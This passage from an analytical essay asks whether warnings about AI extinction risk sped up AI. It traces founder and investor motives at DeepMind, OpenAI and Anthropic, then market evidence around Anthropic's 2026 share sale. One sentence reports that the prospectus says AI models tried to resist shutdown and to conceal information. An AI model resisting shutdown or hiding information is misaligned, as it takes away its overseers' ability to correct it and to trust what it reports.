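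Talk of danger also served a purpose inside DeepMind. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose to see how people reacted, because he wanted people who could think comfortably beyond the current state of the art. Many found the subject "completely bonkers". Very few wanted to work on the risks, however. He told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that this person agreed only to a part-time role, fearing that giving up capabilities work would damage their career.

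Patel asked Legg whether companies founded for the sake of safety had mainly sped up AI. Legg thought DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, "maybe" by a bit, but that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway. DeepMind had no part, for example, in ImageNet, the collection of labelled images that brought much investment into the field. Legg has an interest in this answer because it reduces his responsibility. But if he is right, even a warning solely responsible for DeepMind's existence would have advanced AI by a few years at most.

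Hassabis needed less persuading than Legg. In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. Mallaby describes him as a scientist who hoped to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding the world. Hassabis wanted to build AI out of curiosity, but he did share the belief that it would be safest if a single elite team built it in seclusion, and this affected how he wanted to build it.

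### Why Peter Thiel paid

DeepMind's first important investor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. According to *The Optimist*, Hagey's (2025) biography of Altman, Thiel began funding the Singularity Institute in 2005. The next year he, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil set up the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. At the 2010 summit Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, who later invested $2.25 million in DeepMind.

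Thiel has said he thought he was funding people who would build AGI. That weakens this case for the critics, which otherwise looks like a better one because Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years by 2010. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel remembered the institute as "accelerationist utopian". He recalled its message was that technology needed to progress faster and that people should of course be a little careful. By 2015 he felt its members were no longer pushing AI as they had, and had gone from transhumanism to something "Luddite".

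Thiel's memory is probably too simple. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with him from around the time of the second summit, stated that the institute's "chief goal" was to make sure intelligent machines would be friendly to humans, so the institute's worry was clear to a visiting journalist. Thiel had also fallen out with his old friends by the time he gave the Oxford talk, and in 2025 he went much further. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* reported a lecture in which he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. That opinion gives him a reason not to remember that he paid for warnings.

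Nothing suggests that fear of AI made Thiel invest in DeepMind. According to *Book review*, Mallaby found that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it went against prevailing opinion, and that by late 2012 Thiel was refusing to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. He might have lost interest sooner if warnings had made AGI a respectable topic.

The warnings may also have mattered by bringing people together. The institute gave people who took AGI seriously a place to meet, and Thiel, who was rich, was one of them. Yudkowsky did not have to persuade him when he made the introduction. Very few other investors would have listened in 2010, and DeepMind later had enough trouble raising money that Hassabis, who disliked fundraising, sold the company to Google in 2014. Without the summit, DeepMind might well have started later or smaller.

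This counts as a promotion effect if the institute's members and donors came because they feared AI, since their fear would then have indirectly helped DeepMind get its money. It doesn't count if they came because they were excited about the future, as Thiel says he did. Some people at the summits were afraid, some were excited, and many were both.

### Musk and the refuge on Mars

Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is the clearest case of fear of AI leading to investment. He met Hassabis in 2012 and said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity would have a refuge if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that a rogue AI could follow people there. Musk soon invested several million dollars in DeepMind. He said in a 2014 television interview that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return.

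This story is good evidence on all four questions. Hassabis described a danger to Musk, who had the money to invest and gave the danger as his reason for doing so. Musk probably wouldn't have invested otherwise, since he had no AI business then and was busy with cars and rockets.

But Hassabis was a founder talking in private to a potential investor, not making a public statement, so the exchange falls outside the definition of an existential-risk warning. It shows that describing AI as deadly can bring in money from at least one person, but not that an open letter or a philosopher's book would do the same. Musk was also an unusual audience, because he was already spending much of his fortune on protecting humanity from disaster, and Hassabis told him of a disaster that his plan did not cover.

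The money Musk invested in DeepMind mattered less than what followed. He boasted about the investment to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and *Book review* gives this a "possibly important role" in Google's decision to buy DeepMind. Musk tried to buy the company himself in 2014, allegedly to keep it safe for humanity, but DeepMind chose Google, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk also had a late-night argument with Page, who told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. By 2015 Musk was afraid of AI and distrusted Page, whose company now owned the leading AGI company.

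### OpenAI

Sam Altman's blog shows how his public position changed in the year before he approached Musk. In early 2014 he recommended AI as a trend that people were probably ignoring, and wrote that AGI, if it worked, would be the biggest technological development ever. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues for that fear and had come out between those dates. Musk had also praised the book, in August 2014, but he had tried to buy DeepMind before then, so the book can only have strengthened a fear he already had.

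Altman remained enthusiastic despite his fear. The NonZero Newsletter points out that in the same 2015 post he looked forward to a superintelligence that might help people upload themselves and "live forever in computers". He appears to have wanted to build AGI both before and after he said publicly that it was dangerous.

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had concluded that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the new laboratory should aim to create the first general AI, treat safety as a basic requirement, and use the technology to empower individuals.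 Musk agreed.

Altman's email to Musk, sent seven months before OpenAI launched, is a very clear example of the "better us than them" argument. In a few lines, Altman states the danger, the rival and the conclusion. Both men had read the public warnings about AI, including Bostrom's book.

Altman may have tailored the email to Musk. He was asking for support from someone he knew to be afraid of AI and angry with Google, so he had good reason to mention both. That makes the email weaker evidence of what moved Altman, but it is still good evidence about Musk. If Altman chose the argument because he expected it to work, a year of alarming books and conversations had made Musk easier to persuade. Musk became OpenAI's most important early donor.

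DeepMind's attempt to manage the danger seems to have helped its new competitor. In 2015 it held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and both Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended. According to the passage from Mallaby in *Book review*, Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. Mallaby's account leans towards Hassabis, with whom he spoke for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby also offers the harsher view that Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he could not build it himself. Either fear of extinction or resentment of a rival could have led Musk to fund OpenAI.

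Other people at OpenAI had different motives. Ilya Sutskever, a researcher whom Musk and Altman recruited from Google, loved that OpenAI revered its engineers, because he found that academics looked down on engineers.

If nobody had warned about AI, Altman might still have started an AGI company at some point, given what he wrote in 2014, but Musk seems less likely to have funded one. A later company would probably have had ordinary investors from the beginning, and it might not have recruited Sutskever. The warnings therefore probably explain why OpenAI started when it did and as a non-profit, even if something similar would eventually have appeared.

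Musk continued to warn about AI while funding it. In 2017 he urged a meeting of US governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Less than a week earlier, Sutskever had emailed Musk about OpenAI's prospects, including the aim to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", according to Gregory Warner in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*. Musk's behaviour was consistent if he thought OpenAI was safer than its competitors, but a critic would also expect it from someone using public alarm to help a private project.

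### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic's founders were already building frontier AI before they started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreements, including over how to handle safety. They had long been concerned about safety. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety.

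Worry about AI also affected who invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. He has traced his concern about AI to reading Yudkowsky's essays, and he had helped found a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds work on reducing such risks, also invested in that round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, led a second round of $580 million in 2022. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Many people in the movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

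Tallinn's investment is in one respect a better example than Musk's, because Yudkowsky wrote his essays for the public and meant them to alarm people. Tallinn read them, became alarmed, and years later invested in a company that builds frontier AI. Yudkowsky did not recommend this in the essays, so the promotion was unintended.

Yet Anthropic might have raised the money from investors with no interest in extinction risk, perhaps on worse terms or with more pressure to release products, because its founders had worked on GPT-3, then the most impressive language model in the world. If the founders had been less worried, they would probably have kept building AI at OpenAI. The warnings helped to split one frontier company into two but did not bring these researchers into AI.

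That division had the kind of consequences that race models predict. According to *Book review*, *The Infinity Machine* reports that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. If the story is right, a company whose founders wanted to be careful hurried its rival without releasing anything. Once the public had taken to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

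Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose name reflects the worry. The encyclopedia article *Ilya Sutskever* quotes his promise that the company's first product would be "the safe superintelligence" and that it would do nothing else until then. The company raised $1 billion that September from firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital.

Investors gave Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, a billion dollars when it had no product and no plan to release one soon, but they would probably have backed him whatever he had called it. The same article attributes the company's later valuation of $32 billion largely to his reputation for building successful AI systems. Marc Andreessen's firm invested even though Andreessen had published an essay the year before that ridiculed the idea of AI killing everyone.

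### The answers side by side

| Decision | Warning or enthusiasm? | Did it reach the person who decided? | Does that person say it mattered? | Would they have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg co-founds DeepMind (2010) | Enthusiasm in 2000, warnings by 2008 | Yes, both | Yes: he credits the talk in 2000 and Kurzweil's book, and in 2008 he argued for making the first AGI as safe as possible | Probably |
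| Thiel funds DeepMind (2010) | Mostly enthusiasm | Yes, through the institute he funded | He says he was backing progress | Yes, if he had met the founders some other way |
| Musk funds DeepMind (after 2012) | Warning, but a private one | Yes, from Hassabis in person | Yes | Probably not |
| Altman and Musk start OpenAI (2015) | Warning, with distrust of Google | Yes | Yes, in emails from the time | Altman perhaps, later; Musk probably not |
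| The Amodeis and colleagues start Anthropic (2021) | Warning | Yes | Yes | They would probably have stayed at OpenAI |
| Tallinn leads Anthropic's first round (2021) | Warning | Yes, through Yudkowsky's essays | Yes, as the source of his concern | Probably not, though others might have paid |
| Investors fund Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Mostly the founder's reputation | Yes, in the company's name | Not clearly | Probably |

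DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all received money from people who feared AI. Much of it came from Musk and Tallinn, who were rich and already wanted to spend money on humanity's survival. The table contains less evidence that warnings led people to become AI researchers, since Legg, Hassabis, Sutskever and Amodei had all chosen the field for other reasons.

### Reasons to distrust the stories

Most of this evidence consists of people's accounts of their own motives, often given long afterwards. Legg has named two influences on the same period of his life. Thiel's recollection of the institute seems rather different from *Reason*'s description of it. The documents from 2008 and 2015 deserve more weight than anything said since, because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen later.

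Founders also benefit from saying that fear moved them, because protecting humanity sounds like a better reason to build AI than money or fame. Musk has a further interest, since his lawsuit argued that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose for which he gave it money. The case has also produced evidence of more ordinary concerns. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022. Altman argued that a plan under discussion would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He may have thought having fewer competitors was safer, but it would also have been good for business.

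A scientist may find the work irresistible and look for a reason afterwards. *Book review* reports that Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, why he did his research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". A founder with the same motive could give investors and journalists the usual arguments instead.

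The most serious problem with founding histories is that they include only people who founded something. Someone who heard a warning in 2008 and decided to stay out of AI has no company, biographer or emails in a court record. The histories would look the same even if a hundred people had left the field for each person who, like Legg, stayed.

Yudkowsky has written at length about giving up his plan to build a superintelligence. He had a funder, but he stopped in late 2002 because he had become convinced of the danger. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had also sort of convinced another would-be builder, who exclaimed that he had almost destroyed the world. Neither was necessarily close to succeeding, so the deterrent effect may have been nil, but both had believed they were going to build a superintelligence and changed their minds because of an argument about danger.

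Others heard the same argument and ignored it. Goertzel was an adviser to the Singularity Institute and had discussed Friendly AI with Yudkowsky since 2000. In 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* and carried on with his own AI project. Yudkowsky stopped, Legg tried to be first and Goertzel paid little attention, so the warning alone is a poor predictor of what people who hear it will do.

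Yudkowsky suggests in his essay that one reason stopping was rare is that people who wanted to build AGI immediately lost status with colleagues and the public if they said "I'm not ready to write code." Saying so would have been even harder for a start-up founder who had promised investors a return in five years. People who believed a warning could keep their position if they announced a safer project, but not if they gave up.

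### Altman's post and Yudkowsky's verdict

The critics' favourite evidence is a tweet Altman posted on 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot. He wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly any respectable person would discuss AGI, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

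Altman was at least partly teasing. Yudkowsky had spent years saying that people like Altman would get everyone killed, and had criticised him on the same site two months earlier, so *Smoking Robot* treats the post as a retort. Saying that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to advance the technology he fears was an effective insult. The claim is also impossible to test, and it fits Altman much better than Yudkowsky.

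The specific claims hold up better. Yudkowsky did help DeepMind get funding by introducing its founders to Thiel. He may have interested many people in AGI, though Altman did not say whether they read him as an enthusiast or as someone warning of disaster, and he had been both. The claim about OpenAI is the most important and the hardest to check. Yudkowsky says he told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish. If Altman's account is also true, Yudkowsky convinced them that AI was dangerous but not that starting OpenAI was the wrong response.

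One prominent backer of AI has thanked Yudkowsky, perhaps with some irony, for speeding it up. Thiel, who knew everyone involved and invested in both DeepMind and OpenAI, sees the influence of people like Yudkowsky differently. In the interview transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he said that the people who warn about AI were "winning the arguments" and predicted that governments would regulate or outlaw it. He thinks heavy regulation has already been very bad for progress in fields such as medicine.

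Yudkowsky blames the people who heard the warning about AI and built it anyway. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival, because it had turned a developing spirit of cooperation into a race to build advanced AI first.

In 2008 he had been just as hard on himself about the years when he promoted superintelligence. He compared his old plan to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head, and he refused to excuse it because he had never had any code to run. Legg and others replied that careful people would lose to careless ones if they waited, an argument he recognised because he used to make it himself. He thought the people who made it could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but could not really imagine their own project killing everybody.

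## What investors say and what markets did

Fear of AI helped persuade Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn to invest, but both men were already spending money on humanity's survival. The fund managers and chipmakers who now pay for frontier AI mostly want a return. If warnings attract money from these investors, some of them would probably say so, and the market value of AI companies would tend to rise when someone issues a warning.

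### What investors told reporters

In September 2026, in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios asked several analysts and investors whether talk of extinction worried them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" and explained that his meetings didn't tend to cover whether a company might end civilisation.

Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were looking mainly at revenue, but he thought the danger, if anything, helped the companies. He argued that organisations will need AI to defend themselves against AI. He also welcomed the publicity, saying, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," meaning the tour of investors a company makes before its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public.

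The investor Paul Kedrosky found opinion "all over the map". Some investors feared that doom talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's holding. In the worked example above, a government stake of roughly a quarter would cancel the investor's expected gain from the warning. In June, during a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum had told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. He added that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research.

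Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had quantified the danger. But he worried far more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company.

These remarks show that a professional can hear an extinction warning and see a reason to buy, which some people who reject the promotion claim find hard to believe. But they aren't evidence that anyone bought for that reason. Singh was describing how buyers ought to reason, and named no bank or fund that had done so. Sarma's answer counts against both sides, because a subject that never comes up can neither attract investment nor deter it. The remarks also come from only five people, four of them quoted by one reporter in a single article. A reporter covering an AI share sale would be less likely to call investors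 whom the warnings had put off AI altogether.

Investors may also say little about extinction because they cannot price it. In *How do you price the end of the world?*, Hoffman and Goswami (2026) considered what Anthropic and OpenAI might have to tell buyers now that fear of extinction was mainstream. Government bonds would be as worthless as shares after human extinction, so Malek's preference for worrying about software failures makes financial sense even for someone who takes extinction seriously.

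### The Anthropic share sale

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares, on 26 October 2026. It wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also reported that AI models, including its own, had tried to resist shutdown and to conceal information. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

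US securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the important risks of buying them, and buyers who lose money can sue if it left one out. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's list runs from page 26 to page 120. The State of AI, a newsletter, contrasts this with the company's earlier warnings, which did it little harm and set it apart as the careful laboratory. Because a company is legally liable for these disclosures, they are more credible than a speech and a poor example of marketing.

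Readers disagreed about the tone of Anthropic's S-1. In *AI's exciting investment opportunity* (2026), Carpenter treated it as a horror story. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot", and tried to sound like a normal company. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic softened its language about extinction just when it had the most shares to sell, which is the opposite of what an executive who believed that doom attracts capital would have done.

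The prospectus does come closer to what critics describe in its discussion of using AI to improve AI. According to Mowshowitz, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve it. In the risk pages, Anthropic wrote that the dangers will increase as AI systems automate AI research. Investors therefore read about the same capability as both a selling point and a hazard, but they did not need to infer it from the hazard because Anthropic had already described it directly.

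Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in its initial public offering, above its expected range of $70 to $78, after increasing the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million, as Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. That valued the company at $1.5 trillion. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for the rocket company SpaceX's sale in June. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

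Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had taken up an option on another 147 million shares, which brought the proceeds to about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price. Several of them sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so they had a business reason to keep Anthropic well funded whatever they thought about extinction risk.

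All this shows that the warnings did not stop people from investing, but not that the warnings made them invest. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If buyers would have paid $95 without any warnings, the warnings cost Anthropic $12 a share. If they would have paid only $70, the warnings earned it $13 a share. An observer in November 2026 cannot tell which is true, because both cases end in a successful sale at $83.

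The opposite inference, that the warnings deterred investors, would be just as weak. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's value fell well short of the $2 trillion people had originally anticipated, but it also lists other possible reasons: a scandal at Nvidia, worries about debt and data-centre spending, and the election of lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres.

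Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, declined to buy Anthropic shares. He told *Newsweek* that the price was "too rich" given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or the company's protection from competitors. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised waiting, because shares often become cheaper after a company goes public. Neither mentioned extinction. Months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the good of humanity. That lower price would be a cost of acting on the warnings, since a company that promises to put safety before profit may someday give up profit to keep that promise.

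Some politicians tried to use the warnings against the sale. After Coxon resigned, David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, said that the sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted more scrutiny before the risks reached public markets. The sale went ahead, but investors in September could not have been sure that it would.

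### How an event study works

Economists have a standard way to estimate whether a piece of news changed a share price. An *event study* compares what the share did when the news came out with what it would probably have done otherwise. The researcher first looks at an earlier period and measures how the share usually moves with the whole market. This gives two numbers: α (alpha), the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β (beta), how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The *abnormal return* on the day of the news is then

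abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Suppose an AI company's α is zero and its β is 1.5. If the market falls 2% on the day of a warning, the company's share price should fall 3%. If it falls only 1%, the abnormal return is +2%, even though shareholders lost money. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react to it.

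The method works only if nothing else important happened to the company at the same time, a hard condition for AI companies to meet. It also requires a share price, but Anthropic's shares did not trade on a stock exchange until 19 November 2026, and OpenAI was still private when its chief executive signed the extinction statement of 2023. For earlier warnings, a researcher would have to study companies such as Nvidia or Microsoft, which have many other businesses or customers. Anthropic's first day of trading can't be used for an event study either, because there were no earlier prices from which to estimate α and β. First-day gains are also common, since banks often set the offer price a little low.

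### What prices did when companies released new models

Most of the relevant studies concern releases of new AI models. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how fast AI use grew each week and which companies' shares tended to rise when it grew faster. Their data covered 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than four hundred models. Around releases by frontier companies, the shares most exposed to AI use beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, they found a gap of 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other companies had less effect.

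Investors seem to respond within days to evidence of what AI can do. Over the whole sample, from January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by about 0.6% a week. Publicity alone probably doesn't explain this, because the gap did not shrink when Borri and colleagues allowed for how often people searched for AI on Google. This is weak evidence against the idea that warnings raise investment just by getting AI talked about, though search data do not separate frightened people from curious ones.

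Bond prices might be better evidence of fear. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They reasoned that people have less need to save if they expect AI to either make them rich or kill them. In the standard theory, either belief lowers demand for bonds and raises their *yield*, the annual return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it is repaid.

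Yields fell, with an average decline of more than 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates. Counting 15 trading days on either side of each release, and allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they put the probability of so large a movement by chance at about 4%. With 30 days on either side, it was 13%. A different test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. Together, these results are suggestive but not overwhelming.

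They also split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI around the time of 17 releases and pushed it back around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, so bond buyers apparently noticed faster progress. In the simplest version of the theory, the average release lowered the perceived yearly chance of either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering by about a tenth of a percentage point.

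Taken literally, these results mean that investors who saw a better model became no more afraid of extinction, and perhaps less. Andrews and Farboodi don't insist on this reading. The releases might instead have lowered expectations of consumption growth, moved wealth towards rich households that save more, or led investors to think that AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control but rose when they released models anyone could download. Investors could have expected more growth from downloadable models, or more danger, and we can't tell which from bond yields alone.

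A model release is very different from a warning, but their effects are easily confused. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause eight days later, within the period Andrews and Farboodi examined around the release. Their method would therefore have attributed any effect of the letter on bonds to GPT-4.

### What prices did when newspapers wrote about risk

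*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to studying warnings. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. The proportion of the newspaper's articles that mentioned these risks rose from 0.31% to 7.70% over that period. She used a computer program to sort the articles into recurring topics, then matched the topics to seven kinds of risk in a database compiled at MIT. Finally, she tested whether shares more sensitive to news about each kind of risk earned different returns.

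The topics gave her usable measures of four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. She had no usable measure of failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to a loss of control. Only misinformation was reliably related to returns. After adjustment for other influences, shares that moved most closely with misinformation news earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that moved least with it.

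Shen read the articles behind the peaks in the misinformation measure and found that most were about regulation. They covered the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and safety promises by technology companies. She concludes that investors were responding to how clear AI policy was. If so, warnings may affect share prices mainly through the laws and promises they bring about, and clearer rules may even help some companies. But her data end before the autumn of 2026, and her study was not designed to test how markets respond to predictions of extinction.

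### A study that would isolate the warnings

None of these studies separates the effect of a warning from the effect of a better model or a new rule. A study that did would start by choosing warnings before anyone looked at the prices, leaving out any that coincided with other big news. For example, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, the day Nvidia's market value first touched $1 trillion, but that rise was due to Nvidia's forecast of enormous sales the week before. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 should also be left out, because the announcement revealed a new capability and a new danger together.

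The next step would be to measure how each warning changed people's expectations, possibly by adapting Andrews and Farboodi's use of Metaculus. If warnings of danger attract investment because they suggest AI is powerful, AI shares should rise mainly after warnings that make forecasters expect general AI sooner. They should barely move, or fall, after warnings that change only the estimated chance of disaster. Prediction markets on new laws could show whether a fall came from fear of regulation.

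The study would also need many warnings. Suppose an AI share's abnormal return typically varies by 2.5 percentage points from day to day. If a single warning raised the price by 1%, the effect would be hard to distinguish from this ordinary variation. With 25 unrelated warnings, the typical error in the average would shrink to 2.5 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.5 points, making an average effect of 1% barely detectable. The hardest part might be finding 25 warnings that surprised investors and came on days without other relevant news. Most of what executives now say about extinction repeats earlier statements, and traders have no reason to react to something they have already heard.

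Even a good event study would miss slow effects. Musk, for example, grew more afraid of AI over several years, and the change did not show up in any share price. A higher share price also gives a company no money until it sells new shares, though it makes raising money cheaper.

### Revenue as the rival explanation

Anthropic's sales give investors a simpler reason to fund it. The company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a filing of 2 November 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A business that grows twelvefold in a year would attract investors even without warnings about extinction. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, credited demand for the company's Claude models and its programming tool, Claude Code. Borri and colleagues found that AI use in OpenRouter's records was concentrated in programming, technology and science,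 which also suggests that people buy AI for practical work. However, OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and programmers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

News about revenue also seems to move Anthropic's perceived value in the expected direction. When the company's third-quarter figures came out in late October, showing that revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months, prediction markets implied that its value fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks it would have fallen further if people had not already known that the quarter was difficult.

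A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Carpenter notes that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz's growth figure implies that about $4.7 billion of it came in the first quarter. In late May, private investors valued the company at $965 billion, or roughly 50 times annual revenue at the first-quarter pace. In November, public investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The loudest warnings in years came between those dates, yet investors paid less for each dollar of revenue. Slower growth and a falling stock market probably explain the drop. But if the autumn's warnings had greatly increased demand for AI shares, these valuations might have shown some sign of it.

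Revenue can't explain all of the investment. An investor who pays 22 times a company's annual revenue is paying mostly for what the company might become, and beliefs about that could come partly from years of hearing that AI will transform or end the world. Revenue also can't explain the early funding rounds, when the frontier companies had little or nothing to sell.

The warnings may also affect revenue. If Singh is right, some customers buy AI because they are afraid of it. Others may choose Anthropic because a company that worries about disaster sounds like a safe supplier. In both cases the warnings would raise revenue, which would attract investors who had paid no attention to the warnings. Researchers could check this by surveying corporate customers about what they would have bought without the warnings.

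Financial analysts' greatest fear gives the critics some unexpected support. In the worst case described by ION Analytics, a financial information company, cheap models from competitors such as DeepSeek drive the price of AI almost to zero, while customers decide that AI agents are too unreliable for important work. In this scenario, AI turns out to be weak and ordinary. A warning that AI could take over the world implies the opposite, and might reassure an investor who half believed it. It would be less reassuring about Anthropic in particular, because a rival's cheap model could be just as powerful.

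### One man's forecast, warning and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast rapid AI progress, warned about its dangers and also raised money from investors. He had worked at OpenAI on keeping superhuman AI under control, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a roughly 165-page essay. The essay argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that superintelligence could soon follow, and that people might lose control of it. He wanted much tighter security at AI companies and expected the US government to take charge of AGI development.

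When the essay came out, he was starting an investment firm, which he named after it. His first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. It bought shares in chip, power and infrastructure companies that would gain from AI's growth, and had a stake in Anthropic.

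The essay clearly gave the same readers both a warning and an investment pitch, but it is much less clear that the warning persuaded them to invest. The essay contains long arguments about how much computing power and electricity AI will need, and investors could have used these to decide which shares to buy even if it had left out the danger of losing control. Aschenbrenner also distanced himself from people who wanted to halt AI, and he argued that the United States had to build it before China did.

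Later investors had an even simpler reason to join, because the fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, according to the same report. People will invest with someone who has that record whatever they think of the essay. The most revealing evidence would be what the first backers said to one another in 2024, before the fund had any returns. The critics would have a strong case if those backers wrote that the danger had convinced them of AI's power. Messages about chips and electricity would make it look more like an ordinary investment in a forecast they found convincing.

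## Whether warnings led governments to build AI or restrain it

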